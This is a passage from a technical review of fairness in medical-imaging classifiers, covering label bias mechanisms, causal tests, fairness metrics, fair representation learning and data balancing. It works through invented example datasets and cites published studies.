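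| Well people with the feature | 80 (10%) | 160 (17.8%) |
| *Labelled ill, with feature* | 80 | 80 |
| *Labelled ill, without feature* | 20 | 20 |
| *Labelled healthy, with feature* | 160 | 160 |
| *Labelled healthy, without feature* | 740 | 740 |
| True risk for someone with the feature | 67% | 33% |

The four rows in italics are all that a developer can observe about group 1, and they are identical under both accounts. Any statistic calculated from group, feature and label is therefore the same under both, and a larger dataset would not help distinguish them.

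A model trained on these labels estimates a 33% chance of illness for members of group 1 with the feature. If doctors missed half of the illnesses, the true risk is twice that, and the images need new labels. If the labels are correct, the estimate is already right, and correcting for missed illnesses would wrongly double it.

The correct-label account needs two differences between the groups, in prevalence and in presentation, while the other account needs only an annotation disparity. Simplicity is not enough to choose between them, because one mechanism can also imitate another on its own. Suppose that 20% of the 1,000 people in group 1 are ill, and that doctors miss half of the illnesses and wrongly diagnose one in eight healthy people, regardless of the feature. They then label 200 people ill, of whom 90 have the feature, and 800 people healthy, of whom 150 have it. Correct labels would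 give the same counts if the feature appeared in 45% of the ill and 19% of the healthy, which is a pure presentation disparity. Someone with the feature has a 67% risk of illness if the doctors made these errors, and a 38% risk if the labels are correct.

Knowing the mechanism would not settle the question of fairness. Jones and colleagues pair a fair example with an unfair one for each mechanism, and state that observational data cannot distinguish the causal structures within a pair. In the earlier example of selection, half of group 1's ill people were missing from the dataset, and 11% of the group's remaining members were ill. A complete sample of a group in which 11% of people really are ill would look the same.

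Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, discuss a common special case. Doctors diagnose only about a quarter of true cases of intimate partner violence, and that share varies between racial groups. Without further assumptions, nobody can tell whether such a condition is rare or merely underreported. Their method makes three assumptions: nobody receives the diagnosis wrongly, every true case within a group has the same chance of being diagnosed, and people with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition in every group. In the notation used here, it follows that

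$$P(Y=1 \mid x, a) = P(Z=1 \mid x)\;P(Y=1 \mid Z=1, a)$$

We can observe only the product of the two factors, so doubling one and halving the other would fit the data equally well. But the unknown constant cancels when we divide one group's prevalence by another's, so the method can estimate how much more common the condition is in one group than in another.

In the invented records, members of group 1 are half as likely as members of group 0 to be labelled "ill", whether they have the feature (33% against 67%) or not (2.6% against 5.3%). Someone using the method would conclude that the illness is equally common in both groups and that doctors record it half as often in group 1. That conclusion is right under the first account but wrong under the second, in which the illness is twice as common in group 0.

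Shanmugam and Pierson suggest checking the assumptions by testing whether a less restricted model fits the labels better. Here it would not, so both accounts pass the check. They acknowledge that such checks can expose some false assumptions but cannot confirm that the assumptions are true. They also show that their estimate remains a lower bound on the disparity if the same symptoms indicate a higher risk in the group where the condition is more common. That holds under the second account, where the true ratio is 2 and the estimate is 1.

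### Testing a short list of explanations

Data can help identify the mechanism when other knowledge has already narrowed the possibilities. Jones and colleagues accept that tests of conditional independence may be enough in fields where datasets share a common causal structure, but they doubt that medical imaging is one of those fields.

Pfohl and colleagues worked out what such tests would find under several graphs. They included the whole input $X$, the label $Y$ and the group $A$ in their graphs, but no hidden condition $Z$, so they treated the label as the truth. For each graph, they asked whether differences in the inputs, the label or the model's score could explain a model's unequal performance across groups. The table gives the answers for the best possible model that does not receive the group as an input.

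| Graph | Direction | What differs between groups | What explains unequal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | input causes label | $P(X)$ | the inputs, or the score |
| Outcome shift | input causes label | $P(Y \mid X)$ | none of the three |
| Label shift | label causes input | $P(Y)$ | the label |
| Presentation shift | label causes input | $P(X \mid Y)$ | none of the three |
| Complex shift | either | both differences for that direction | none of the three |

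In all of these graphs, even the best possible model may perform better for some groups than for others, whether or not it receives the group as an input. Equal performance on every measure is guaranteed only if scores and labels have the same joint distribution in each group, and any of these shifts normally changes that distribution. An accuracy gap is therefore weak evidence of unfairness under all of these shifts, not only under a presentation disparity, even with unlimited and representative data.

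Pfohl and colleagues propose weighted comparisons to find out what causes a performance gap. The evaluator chooses a control variable $V$, such as the label, and gives each person a weight proportional to $P(A=a \mid V)$, so that $V$ has the same distribution in the weighted dataset as in group $a$. The evaluator then subtracts the model's performance on the weighted dataset from its performance in group $a$. If the score $R$ and the label $Y$ are independent of the group $A$ given $V$, written $\{R, Y\} \perp A \mid V$, this difference is zero apart from chance. A clear difference is evidence against that independence.

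If a model flags everyone with the feature, its precision is the share of flagged people labeled "ill". The control variable is the label.

| Invented dataset | Precision in group 1 | Precision overall | Overall, reweighted to group 1's label rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence disparity: 10% of group 1 ill | 47% | 59% | 47% |
| Presentation disparity: feature in 40% of group 1's ill | 50% | 60% | 60% |
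| Half of group 1's illnesses unrecorded | 33% | 50% | 39% |

In the first dataset, the rate of illness explains the whole gap. In the second, the groups have the same label rate, so reweighting changes nothing. In the third, the rate of illness explains only part of the gap. An evaluator who knew that the labels were correct and that only one mechanism was present could use this comparison to tell a prevalence disparity from a presentation disparity. Without that knowledge, the third row is ambiguous, because it is consistent with both accounts of the records in group 1.

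Pfohl and colleagues checked their results in simulations, with 50,000 training examples and 20,000 test examples for each graph. Controlling for the inputs removed the gaps in average loss between groups only under covariate shift, or when the inputs almost completely revealed group membership. Controlling for the label generally removed these gaps only under label shift, and only for models that did not receive group membership.

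Pfohl and colleagues also used census records from California to predict two outcomes: whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year (about 950,000 people), and whether a person on a low income had public health insurance (about 730,000). Adding race and ethnicity improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group, and differences in the inputs generally did not explain the gaps in performance. For income, the improvement was smaller and differences in the inputs explained more of the gaps, so the evidence against covariate shift is stronger for insurance. But rejecting covariate shift leaves every other graph in the table possible, and they did not know the true graph for either task.

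Related methods compare two hospitals or regions instead of two groups. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, start from an assumed causal graph and test whether each variable's distribution differs between the two places when its direct causes are held fixed. They applied this test to a model that identified skin conditions from photographs. Its accuracy differed by at most 1 percentage point between age groups on data from two US states, but by 13 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

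The tests found differences in the patients' ages, in how often some conditions occurred among patients of the same age and sex, and in the images of patients with the same condition. Among women over 65 with one diagnosis, for example, the median number of photographs per case was five in Colombia and three in the United States. Schrouff and colleagues point out that a change in the labels could come from different rates of disease or from different ways of diagnosing it, but their test does not distinguish between them.

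*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for identifying the type of shift without labels from the new setting. The method estimates the new prevalence from a diagnostic model's outputs and resamples the old data to match it. It then uses features from a network trained without diagnostic labels to check whether the images still differ. If they do not, the method attributes the shift to prevalence alone. With 1,000 new images, it correctly identified prevalence shifts 95% of the time and combinations of prevalence and image changes 85% of the time.

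Those are good results for monitoring a model in use, but the list of candidates is short. The method cannot distinguish changes in the images caused by new patients from those caused by new scanners without added information about the patients or scanners. Annotation shift is not on the list, and if a hospital changed only how its doctors label images, the images themselves would stay the same.

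### Why selection and separability defeat the tests

All of these tests use only the people included in the dataset. In the sample that lacks half of group 1's ill people, the feature still appears in 80% of the ill and 10% of the well. A weighted comparison that controls for the label would correctly show a difference in prevalence in the sample, but the full population has no such difference. Pfohl and colleagues warn that both ordinary comparisons between groups and tests of conditional independence may be invalid under selection, unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about how the selection happened.

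Separability causes a different problem. Testing whether the group helps predict the label once the input is known requires people from different groups with similar inputs, and there are none if the input reveals the group. The data then behave as if $Y \perp A \mid X$ were true, so the test finds no dependence, whichever mechanism produced the data.

The test is therefore weakest where a diagnostic model could use the shortcut most easily, as with sex in chest X-rays. Testing the no-bias condition directly would avoid this difficulty, because that condition holds only the task-relevant features $X_Z$ fixed. But it would require first separating $X_Z$ from the rest of the image, which is part of the problem the test is meant to help with.

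### What fairness metrics assume

Jones and colleagues suggested that conflicting fairness metrics assume different unbiased datasets. Anthis and Veitch give a similar idea a precise form, using counterfactual fairness as the standard: a person should receive the same prediction as they would have received if they had belonged to another group. Nobody can observe this directly. They therefore asked when it is equivalent to one of three metrics that can be calculated from data, where $\hat{Y}$ is a yes-or-no prediction:

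- **Demographic parity**, $\hat{Y} \perp A$: the model makes positive predictions equally often in every group.
- **Equalized odds**, $\hat{Y} \perp A \mid Y$: among people with the same label, it makes positive predictions equally often in every group.
- **Calibration**, $Y \perp A \mid \hat{Y}$: among people with the same prediction, the label is equally common in every group. This is the sufficiency check applied to yes-or-no predictions.

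A counterfactually fair model can use only the part of the input that the group does not affect. If there is no presentation disparity, that part is $X_Z$, and d-separation shows which fairness metric a model based on $X_Z$ will satisfy.

| Setting | Path between $X_Z$ or $Y$ and $A$ | Equivalent metric |
|---|---|---|
| The group affects errors in the label | $X_Z \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y \leftarrow A$ | demographic parity |
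| Selection on the label and the group | $X_Z \leftarrow Y \rightarrow S \leftarrow A$ | equalized odds |
| Selection on the predictors and the group | $Y \leftarrow X_Z \rightarrow S \leftarrow A$ | calibration |

With label errors, the collider at $Y$ blocks the path between $X_Z$ and the group, so predictions based on $X_Z$ are unrelated to the group. Holding $Y$ fixed would open the path, which is why equalized odds fails. When selection depends on the label, the dataset contains only people selected at $S$, so the path is open until we hold $Y$ fixed. The paper's example is a dataset of laboratory tests, which people are more likely to have if they are ill or better off. Selection can also depend on the predictors, as when a bank has records only of people whose finances led them to apply there. In that case, holding $X_Z$ fixed blocks the path between the label and the group.

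Anthis and Veitch tested this by adding an artificial group attribute and each of the three biases in turn to a public income dataset. With label errors, an ordinary model was more accurate than a counterfactually fair one on the biased data (82.8% versus 77.0%) but less accurate on unbiased data (80.3% versus 82.0%). The fair model satisfied demographic parity almost exactly but violated equalized odds and calibration. Under the two kinds of selection, it satisfied equalized odds and calibration respectively, as predicted.

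Someone who already knows the setting can use the theorem to choose a metric, but can't use the metrics to identify an unknown setting. In the ambiguous records, a rule that flags everyone with the feature selects 24% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. It fails equalized odds because it flags 10% of the people labeled "healthy" in group 0 and 17.8% in group 1. It also fails calibration because 67% of the flagged people in group 0 are labeled "ill", compared with 33% in group 1. These results are the same whether doctors missed half of the illnesses, in which case both failures come from the labels and the rule treats the groups alike, or the labels are correct and the failures are real.

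Measuring a gap against biased labels can exaggerate it as well as hide it. When Parikh and colleagues enlarged half of one group's outlines in an image segmentation task, the gap between groups was 8.3 points when measured against the altered outlines and 1.7 against the correct ones. They warn that trying to close the measured gap could increase the bias.

The theorem also conflicts in one case with the advice in *No Fair Lunch*, which favours demographic parity when a dataset contains unfair pathways. If half of group 1's ill people are missing from the dataset because of unequal access to care, the rule that flags everyone with the feature selects 24% of group 0 and 18% of group 1. This violates demographic parity in the dataset, although the rule would select 24% of each group in the full population. Equalized odds is the right criterion here, and the rule satisfies it by flagging 80%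 of the ill and 10% of the well in both groups. Enforcing demographic parity on the selected data would mean treating people with the same feature differently for no good reason.

Anthis and Veitch assume that faithfulness holds and that nothing else affects both the group and the other variables. They also exclude cases where features affected by the group carry their own information about the label. This exclusion rules out most presentation disparities, including the one in the correct-label account of group 1.

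### Evidence from outside the dataset

A few more reliable labels can be enough to distinguish the two accounts. Group 1 has 160 members who have the feature and are labeled "healthy". Half of them are ill under one account, and none are under the other. If half are ill, reliably testing ten of them at random would find no illness less than one time in a thousand. Testing ten people at random from all 900 labeled "healthy" would be less informative, because only 100 of the 900 would be ill under the same account, and the tests would find no illness about 31% of the time.

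*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) describes a check of this kind. A radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that software had labelled "no finding", roughly 200 from each combination of sex and ethnicity. The label was right only 64.1% of the time. Its accuracy also varied with age, matching differences in the classifiers' performance, which suggests that bad labels may explain the poor results for the oldest patients. However, the radiologist saw only the report text, so the check could reveal the software's mistakes but not diseases the original doctor had missed.

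Determining whether selection caused a disparity requires records of how the data were collected. If a clinic's own files listed 200 ill members of group 1 and the dataset contained only 100, selection would clearly be the cause of the lower prevalence. The referral records in the NACC dementia data provided similar evidence, although they could not explain the whole gap. Jones and colleagues ask the creators of medical datasets to be more open about how they collect and curate them, since nobody can make informed assumptions about bias without this information.

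Knowledge of the disease can also make one account more plausible. The correct-label account requires well members of group 1 to have the feature almost twice as often as well members of group 0. A doctor may know of a harmless condition that produces the same sign and is more common in group 1, which would support this account. If no such condition is known, underdiagnosis becomes more likely, but not certain. Experiments provide stronger evidence. For example, researchers showed in pigs that skin pigment weakens a pulse oximeter's signal.

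Jones and colleagues organise such reasoning into three steps:

1. **Identify the mechanism.** Does the disease look different in different groups? Is it more common in some of them? Do similar people in different groups receive different labels?
2. **Judge each pathway.** Is it fair, given the earlier questions about deployment, biology and medical ethics?
3. **Choose methods and metrics.** Ordinary training is probably appropriate if the pathways are fair. If they are unfair, the options depend on the mechanism.

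The first step is harder than it looks because its three questions cannot be answered reliably from the dataset's records alone. In the invented dataset, the recorded rates of illness are 20% and 10%, the feature appears in 10% and 17.8% of the people labelled healthy, and 67% and 33% of the people with the feature are labelled ill. Someone using only these records would answer yes to all three questions, whichever account was true. The procedure is therefore useful only if the answers draw on evidence about how people fell ill, entered the dataset and received their labels. Jones and colleagues admit that the procedure may be difficult to apply, but they argue that the attempt can still expose gaps in knowledge, and that every method makes such assumptions whether or not its users state them.

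Outside evidence may determine some arrows in a causal graph but not others. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) presents a method for training fair models in this situation. Independence tests cannot distinguish between graphs that imply the same independences, such as a chain and a fork, so they identify only a class of graphs and leave the direction of some arrows unknown. To reduce the number of tests, the method first groups the variables into clusters and estimates a graph of the clusters. It then lists possible sets of variables to adjust for, at least one of which is right for the true graph. During training, it penalises the model for the worst unfairness measured using any of these sets. A model is fair in this sense if changing the sensitive attribute would not change the distribution of the model's predictions when the features it may legitimately use are held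 fixed.

Protecting against the worst case is a sensible response to an uncertain graph, and in Chikahara's experiments it balanced fairness and accuracy better than existing methods. But the guarantees assume faithfulness and no hidden common causes among the features. The two accounts of group 1 differ in how the recorded label relates to an unobserved condition. The method has no variable for that condition, so it cannot protect against choosing the wrong account.

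## Removing sensitive information, balancing and synthetic data

Developers often cannot tell which mechanism produced a shortcut, so remedies that seem to work for any mechanism are attractive. One is to train the model to discard information about the group. Others are to balance the training data or add artificial images to it. All of these work better for some mechanisms than for others.

### Hiding the group from the classifier

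In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) proposed converting each person's data into a new representation that reveals nothing about the person's group but keeps as much other information as possible. An impartial body would compute the representations, and a company could then train any classifier on them. If the representations are unrelated to the group, any decision based only on them is also unrelated to it.

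Their method describes each person by the probabilities of belonging to several prototypes, which are reference points in the space of the data. Training looks for prototypes that make a weighted sum of three losses small:

$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{group}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{input}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{label}}$$

Here $L_{\text{group}}$ measures how differently the two groups are spread over the prototypes, $L_{\text{input}}$ is the error in reconstructing the original data, and $L_{\text{label}}$ is the error in predicting the label.

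Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, used adversarial training instead of prototypes. In their version, an encoder turns the input into a representation $R$, from which a predictor estimates the label and an adversary guesses the group. Apart from an optional term for reconstructing the input, training aims for

$$\min_{\text{encoder, predictor}} \; \max_{\text{adversary}} \; \big[\, \gamma\, E(Y, R) + \beta\, D(A, R) \,\big]$$

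where $E$ is the prediction error and $D$ is higher the better the adversary guesses the group. Without $E$, the encoder could succeed by giving everyone the same representation. The networks take turns to improve, and the balance between them is delicate. A very strong adversary gives the encoder little guidance on how to hide the group, while fooling a weak one proves little.

Madras, Creager and colleagues matched different adversarial objectives to different measures of fairness in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018). The original, *marginal* form requires $R \perp A$, which guarantees demographic parity for any classifier that uses only $R$. A *class-conditional* form requires $R \perp A \mid Y$, which hides the group only among people with the same label and guarantees equalized odds. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) describes a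 class-conditional method.

D-separation shows which form lets a model keep the task-relevant features $X_Z$ intact. The last column gives the share of people with the feature in the invented datasets.

| Disparity | Is $X_Z \perp A$? | Is $X_Z \perp A \mid Y$? | Groups 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | no | yes, if labels are correct | 24%, 17% |
| Presentation | no | no | 24%, 16% |
| Annotation | yes | no | 24%, 24% |

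Under the prevalence disparity, the feature is less common in group 1 only because fewer of its members are ill. The marginal form counts this difference as information about the group, so the encoder must remove part of the evidence of disease. The class-conditional form does similar damage under an annotation disparity, because holding the label fixed opens the collider at $Y$. Choosing between the two forms therefore involves an assumption about the mechanism.

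### The cost of parity when disease rates differ

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculated a minimum cost for the marginal form. Let $\pi_a$ be the share of group $a$ with a positive label, and suppose a classifier flags the same share $p$ of both groups. If it flags 15% of a group in which 20% are ill, it must be wrong about at least 5% of the group. In general, its error rate in a group is at least $|p - \pi_a|$, so

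$$\text{error}_0 + \text{error}_1 \;\ge\; |p - \pi_0| + |p - \pi_1| \;\ge\; |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

Suppose an illness is perfectly visible and affects 20% of the 1,000 people in group 0 and 10% of the 1,000 people in group 1. An ordinary classifier could classify everyone correctly, but one that satisfies demographic parity would make at least 100 mistakes. This lower bound is zero when the groups have equal label rates, so we cannot use it to determine what happens under a pure presentation disparity.

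Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, measured the downside on five tabular datasets and two diagnostic tasks from CheXpert. In one set of experiments, they widened the difference in prevalence by removing half of the positive cases from the group with fewer (women, in CheXpert). They then trained new classifiers to recover the group from each representation. The table shows results for Dutch census records and for detecting edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs.

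| Dataset and training | AUROC for the label | AUROC for the group | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Census, marginal | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Census, class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Edema, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Edema, marginal | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Edema, class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

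On the census records, hiding the group with the marginal form almost equalised the rates of positive predictions, but made the model much less accurate and opened a large gap in error rates. The class-conditional form avoided both problems. The marginal form did less harm on the X-rays, where it lowered AUROC by only 0.01 and halved the gap in error rates, but its predictions became less well calibrated. How far the average prediction missed the true rate had differed by 1 percentage point between men and women, and this difference grew to 10 points.

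The X-ray representations still contained some information about sex. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the benefits reported in earlier studies may have come from similarly incomplete removal, where the training acted as a mild constraint on the network. This explanation fits the X-ray results, but the experiment did not test it in isolation.

The class-conditional form is also more robust to changes in prevalence after training. It aligns the groups separately among the ill and among the well, so a change in how many people are ill doesn't disturb the alignment. When Parikh and colleagues trained on data with equal prevalence and tested on data with increasingly unequal prevalence, the marginal form's gap in positive predictions grew from 0.02 to 0.19. The class-conditional form's gap in error rates stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03.

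Even the class-conditional form can discard information that doctors need. Suppose one group's patients tend to arrive with more severe disease. If ill people in both groups are forced to have the same distribution of representations, the same representation stands for a different severity in each group. This is the presentation disparity in the first table, where neither form leaves $X_Z$ intact.

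### The proof that fair representations are futile

Jones and colleagues (2024, presented at a conference in 2025) tried to prove a more general result. They claim that if the test data have the same distribution as the training data, a representation cannot both remove sensitive information and preserve everything useful for prediction.

Their definitions use mutual information, $I(U; V)$, which measures how much learning $U$ reduces uncertainty about $V$. It is zero only if the two are independent. A fair representation is *effective* if, in the training data, ordinary training would have encoded the group and the fair representation does not:

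$$I(A; R_{\text{ordinary}}) > I(A; R_{\text{fair}}) = 0$$

It is *harmless* if, in the test data, it is as informative about the label as the whole input:

$$I(Y; R_{\text{fair}}) = I(Y; X_Z, X_A)$$

The proof has six steps:

1. Assume that ordinary training keeps the features needed to predict the label and ignores the rest.
2. The sensitive features $X_A$ depend on the group, so a representation that is independent of the group can use only $X_Z$.
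3. An ordinary representation is independent of the group if and only if the training data satisfy the no-bias condition, $Y \perp X_A \mid X_Z$.
4. An effective representation therefore requires training data that violate this condition. Otherwise there would be nothing to remove.
5. The information in the input splits into two parts, $I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A \mid X_Z)$. A representation based only on $X_Z$ can contain at most the first part, so it is harmless only if the second part is zero, which means that the test data satisfy the no-bias condition.
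6. If the training and test data have the same distribution, they cannot both violate the condition and satisfy it.

The intuition is that discarding information cannot improve the best possible prediction unless that information stops being reliable. Jones and colleagues acknowledge an exception to step 1. An ordinary model trained on too little data may pick up useless sensitive information, and removing that information could then help even on unbiased data. They doubt that this matters much for large modern networks trained on large datasets.

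Unlike Zhao and Gordon's bound, the result is meant to cover all violations of the no-bias condition, including presentation disparities where label rates are equal, but it does not show how large the loss is.

### A counterexample to the proof

Step 2 does not hold in general, because a representation can use $X_A$ and still be independent of the group. Suppose that 20% of each group is ill and that the feature indicates illness in group 0 but health in group 1.

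| | Ill, with feature | Well, with feature | Ill, without | Well, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Group 1 | 0 | 800 | 200 | 0 |

If the image also reveals the group, a network can compute $R = 1$ for members of group 0 with the feature and members of group 1 without it, and $R = 0$ for everyone else. Then $R$ equals $Z$, so it predicts the illness perfectly. It is also independent of the group, because $R = 1$ for 20% of each group. The feature alone appears in 20% of group 0 and 80% of group 1, so a representation based only on $X_Z$ would have to ignore the feature to be independent of the group.

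This dataset strongly violates the no-bias condition. If an ordinary network stores the feature and the group separately, its representation contains group information. Replacing that representation with $R$ would be effective and harmless, even on test data from the same distribution. If ordinary training instead produced $R$, there would be nothing to remove, but step 3 would be false because biased data would have led to a representation without group information.

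In the causal graph, the group affects $R$ along two open paths, one through $X_A$ and one through $X_Z$, and their effects cancel. Step 2 implicitly assumes that such cancellation doesn't happen. Researchers usually justify this by assuming faithfulness, since exact cancellation is extremely rare when probabilities are picked at random. That reasoning doesn't apply to a network trained to hide the group, because its training rewards cancellation.

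Zemel and colleagues considered a similar case in 2013. Good grades in economics might predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sports might be a better predictor in another. Their method can therefore weight the input features differently for each group, which means it uses group membership to compute a representation intended to hide that membership.

*Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) trained networks to recognise attributes such as smiling in photographs of celebrities, with a penalty for unequal rates of positive predictions between groups. It varied the strength of the penalty for 72 pairs of target and protected attributes. In 71 pairs, a stronger penalty tended to make the protected attribute easier to recover from the network's last layer, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. The networks had learned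 to distinguish the groups and treat them differently to equalise the outcomes. Lohaus and colleagues argue that treating groups differently in this way could be unlawful in many situations in the United States.

Lohaus and colleagues applied their penalty to the network's output, not to its internal representation. Fair representation learning should prevent the last layer from revealing the group, but they leave open whether earlier layers would still reveal it.

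### What remains true

A narrower version of the futility result can be proved without step 2. Let $s(X) = P(Y = 1 \mid X)$ be the best estimate of the risk from the whole input. A representation loses no information about the label only if $s(X)$ can be calculated from it. If such a representation is also independent of the group, $s(X)$ must be too. Conversely, if $s(X)$ is independent of the group, it is a fair representation that loses no information about the label. A lossless fair representation therefore exists exactly when the best risk estimates have the same distribution in every group.

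If the group can be read from the input, the best estimates are calibrated within each group, so their average equals the group's label rate:

$$E[s(X) \mid A = a] = P(Y = 1 \mid A = a)$$

When label rates differ between groups, these averages differ too, so the estimates cannot be independent of the group. Every fair representation then loses information. This result applies to any prevalence or annotation disparity that makes the label rates unequal, provided the input reveals the group. Chest X-rays nearly meet this condition for sex.

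When the groups have equal label rates, whether a lossless fair representation exists depends on the full distributions of their estimates. In the earlier example of a presentation disparity, the best estimate is 67% for 24% of group 0 and 5% for the rest, but 50% for 16% of group 1 and 14% for the rest, so no lossless fair representation exists there either. The counterexample works because the two groups' estimates match exactly, which is unlikely with real diseases. The practical advice of Jones and colleagues, to avoid fair representation learning when accuracy matters and deployment will resemble training, therefore still holds in most cases.

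If the input reveals nothing about the group, different label rates do not cause a loss, but there is also no sensitive information to remove. For example, under an annotation disparity with indistinguishable groups, the feature alone contains all the available information and is equally common in both groups.

### The experiments with 660 training runs

The proof does not rule out a benefit when the bias is absent in deployment. Jones and colleagues tested this with the eleven dataset-attribute pairs from their work on separability. They compared ordinary training, an adversarial method that hides the group, and a class-conditional method. They ran each method on four versions of each pair's training data, with five random starting points per version, for a total of 660 runs.

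One version was the original dataset. In each of the others, the researchers altered a random half of the ill people in group 1:

- For a prevalence disparity, they removed these people from the dataset.
- For a presentation disparity, they made the images less sharp.
- For an annotation disparity, they labelled these people "healthy".

The test data were always unaltered. When the training data were unaltered too, removing information about the group never clearly improved accuracy for either group. It reduced accuracy most where the groups were hardest to tell apart. Jones and colleagues suggest that in those cases information about the group is more closely entangled with signs of disease, so the network cannot discard the group information without losing some of the information about disease.

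When the training data were altered, the adversarial method helped mainly under presentation disparities with high separability, where it improved accuracy for group 1. It helped little when group 1's patients were missing or mislabelled. Where separability was low, it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups. Across the three kinds of bias, the method's advantage over ordinary training rose significantly with separability. The class-conditional method showed the same trends.

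The invented datasets suggest why hiding the group helped little when patients were missing or mislabelled. A model without access to the group averages the two groups' rules. If the true risk in deployment is 67% for everyone with the feature, averaging improves the estimates for group 1 but worsens those for group 0.

The success with presentation disparities may be partly due to how the researchers created them. They blurred only the images of ill people in group 1, so blur in the training data indicated both the diagnosis and the group. An ordinary network could learn to use blur to predict illness, and would then miss ill members of group 1 in the sharp test images. An adversary would discourage the network from encoding blur, because blur also identifies group 1. Jones and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the result may not carry over to cases such as pulse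 oximetry, where the group affects the sign of disease itself and a network that discarded the affected feature would lose much of its evidence.

The experiments also treat the original datasets as unbiased, although some probably contain all three disparities. The test data were always unaltered, so the experiments did not examine the central case in the proof, in which the same known bias is present in both training and testing. As in the 2023 experiments, separability varied only between datasets and attributes.

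Researchers had reported that fair representation learning worked on simple coloured digits, but adversarial training failed on CIFAR-10S. The new experiments make it plausible that the structure of the bias explains these conflicting results, but the methods are hard to evaluate in real deployments. Jones and colleagues point out that a proper test needs biased training data and unbiased test data, and anyone with enough unbiased data could train on that instead.

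### Balancing the training data

Instead of changing what the model learns from the data, developers can change the data. In *joint balancing*, they resample or reweight the examples so that the label and the group become independent. Each example with label $y$ and group $a$ receives the weight

$$w(y, a) = \frac{P(y)\,P(a)}{P(y, a)}$$

which gives every group the label rate of the whole dataset. If a developer knows the right rate from another source, the weights can aim for that rate instead.

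The table shows the results of both methods for people with the feature in the invented datasets. In the unbiased setting, 20% of each group is ill and the right estimate is 0.67 for everyone with the feature.

| Disparity in the training data | Group 1 before balancing | Group 1 with its label rate set to 20% | Joint balancing: group 0, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.59, 0.59 |
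| Annotation | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.59, 0.44 |
| Presentation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67, 0.50 |

Balancing fully corrects the prevalence disparity if the developer sets the right label rate. Joint balancing removes the shortcut, but it uses the pooled rate of 15%, so the model's estimates are too low for both groups. The annotation disparity shrinks but does not disappear. The presentation disparity does not change, because the label rates were already equal.

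The difference comes from how the correction changes the odds of a positive label. Raising group 1's label rate from 10% to 20% multiplies those odds by 2.25 for everyone in the group. This is exactly right when the groups differ only in prevalence. But missed illnesses lower the odds more for people with the feature than for people without it, so no single factor can undo their effect. Jiang and Nachum's method has the same limitation.

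In 2024, Schrouff and colleagues proved that balancing produces a model that performs equally well however the association between group and label changes, if two conditions hold. First, $X_Z \perp A \mid Y$ in the original data. This holds for a prevalence disparity with correct labels but fails for presentation and annotation disparities, which agrees with the invented examples. Second, once the group is known, the remaining features must be unrelated to the label and to $X_Z$.

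They also trained networks on altered versions of real datasets. The digit tasks are variants of the earlier one with coloured noise. In the review task, the network predicted whether readers had found a product review helpful, after the researchers had added one of two endings to common words in the reviews. The table compares accuracy on data like the training data with accuracy on data where the unwanted association was absent.

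| Task and training data | Like the training data | Association absent | Worst subgroup, association absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, unbalanced | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Reviews, balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits with a second misleading mark, balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits with entangled colour, balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

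In the simplest task, balancing worked very well, and the colour of the noise could no longer be recovered from the network's representation. Balancing failed when a second mark, a green cross, also correlated with the label, because the data were balanced only for colour. It failed most severely when the colour depended on both the label and the attribute, which corresponds to a presentation disparity. The network then misclassified almost everyone in the worst subgroup.

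The loss of accuracy is harder to judge on the review task. Schrouff and colleagues describe it as high because a network trained on data with balanced labels but an intact shortcut reached 65.8%, but that network could use the shortcut in its own test. When the association was absent, its accuracy was 55.8%, slightly below the balanced network's 58.3%, and its accuracy in the worst subgroup was only 9.2%.

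Schrouff and colleagues use this task to show that balancing is not the same as deleting an arrow from the causal graph. The text of a review influences its rating, so the graph contains the path

$$X_Z \rightarrow Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow A$$

where $U$ is a hidden common cause. The collider at $Y$ blocks the path, so $X_Z$ and $A$ are independent in the original data. Balancing selects examples according to both $Y$ and $A$. This removes the association between those two, but creates one between $X_Z$ and $A$.

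If a developer then trains a model on the balanced data with a penalty to hide $A$, the model has to discard useful parts of $X_Z$. On the reviews, combining balancing with this penalty performed worse than the penalty alone. But on the entangled digits, penalizing dependence between the prediction and the attribute given the label greatly improved results for the worst subgroup. Balancing and a penalty can therefore help or hinder each other, depending on the graph.

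Balancing real data can help only partly. Among the celebrity photographs, about half of the women but only 7% of the men have blond hair. On balanced test data, a network trained on the original photographs recognised blond hair with 31.4% accuracy in the worst subgroup. Training on balanced data raised this to 67.4%, and pre-training on a large image collection raised it further to 72.6%, still well below the overall accuracy of 87.4%. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that hair colour also correlates with another attribute they had not balanced.

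### Adding artificial images

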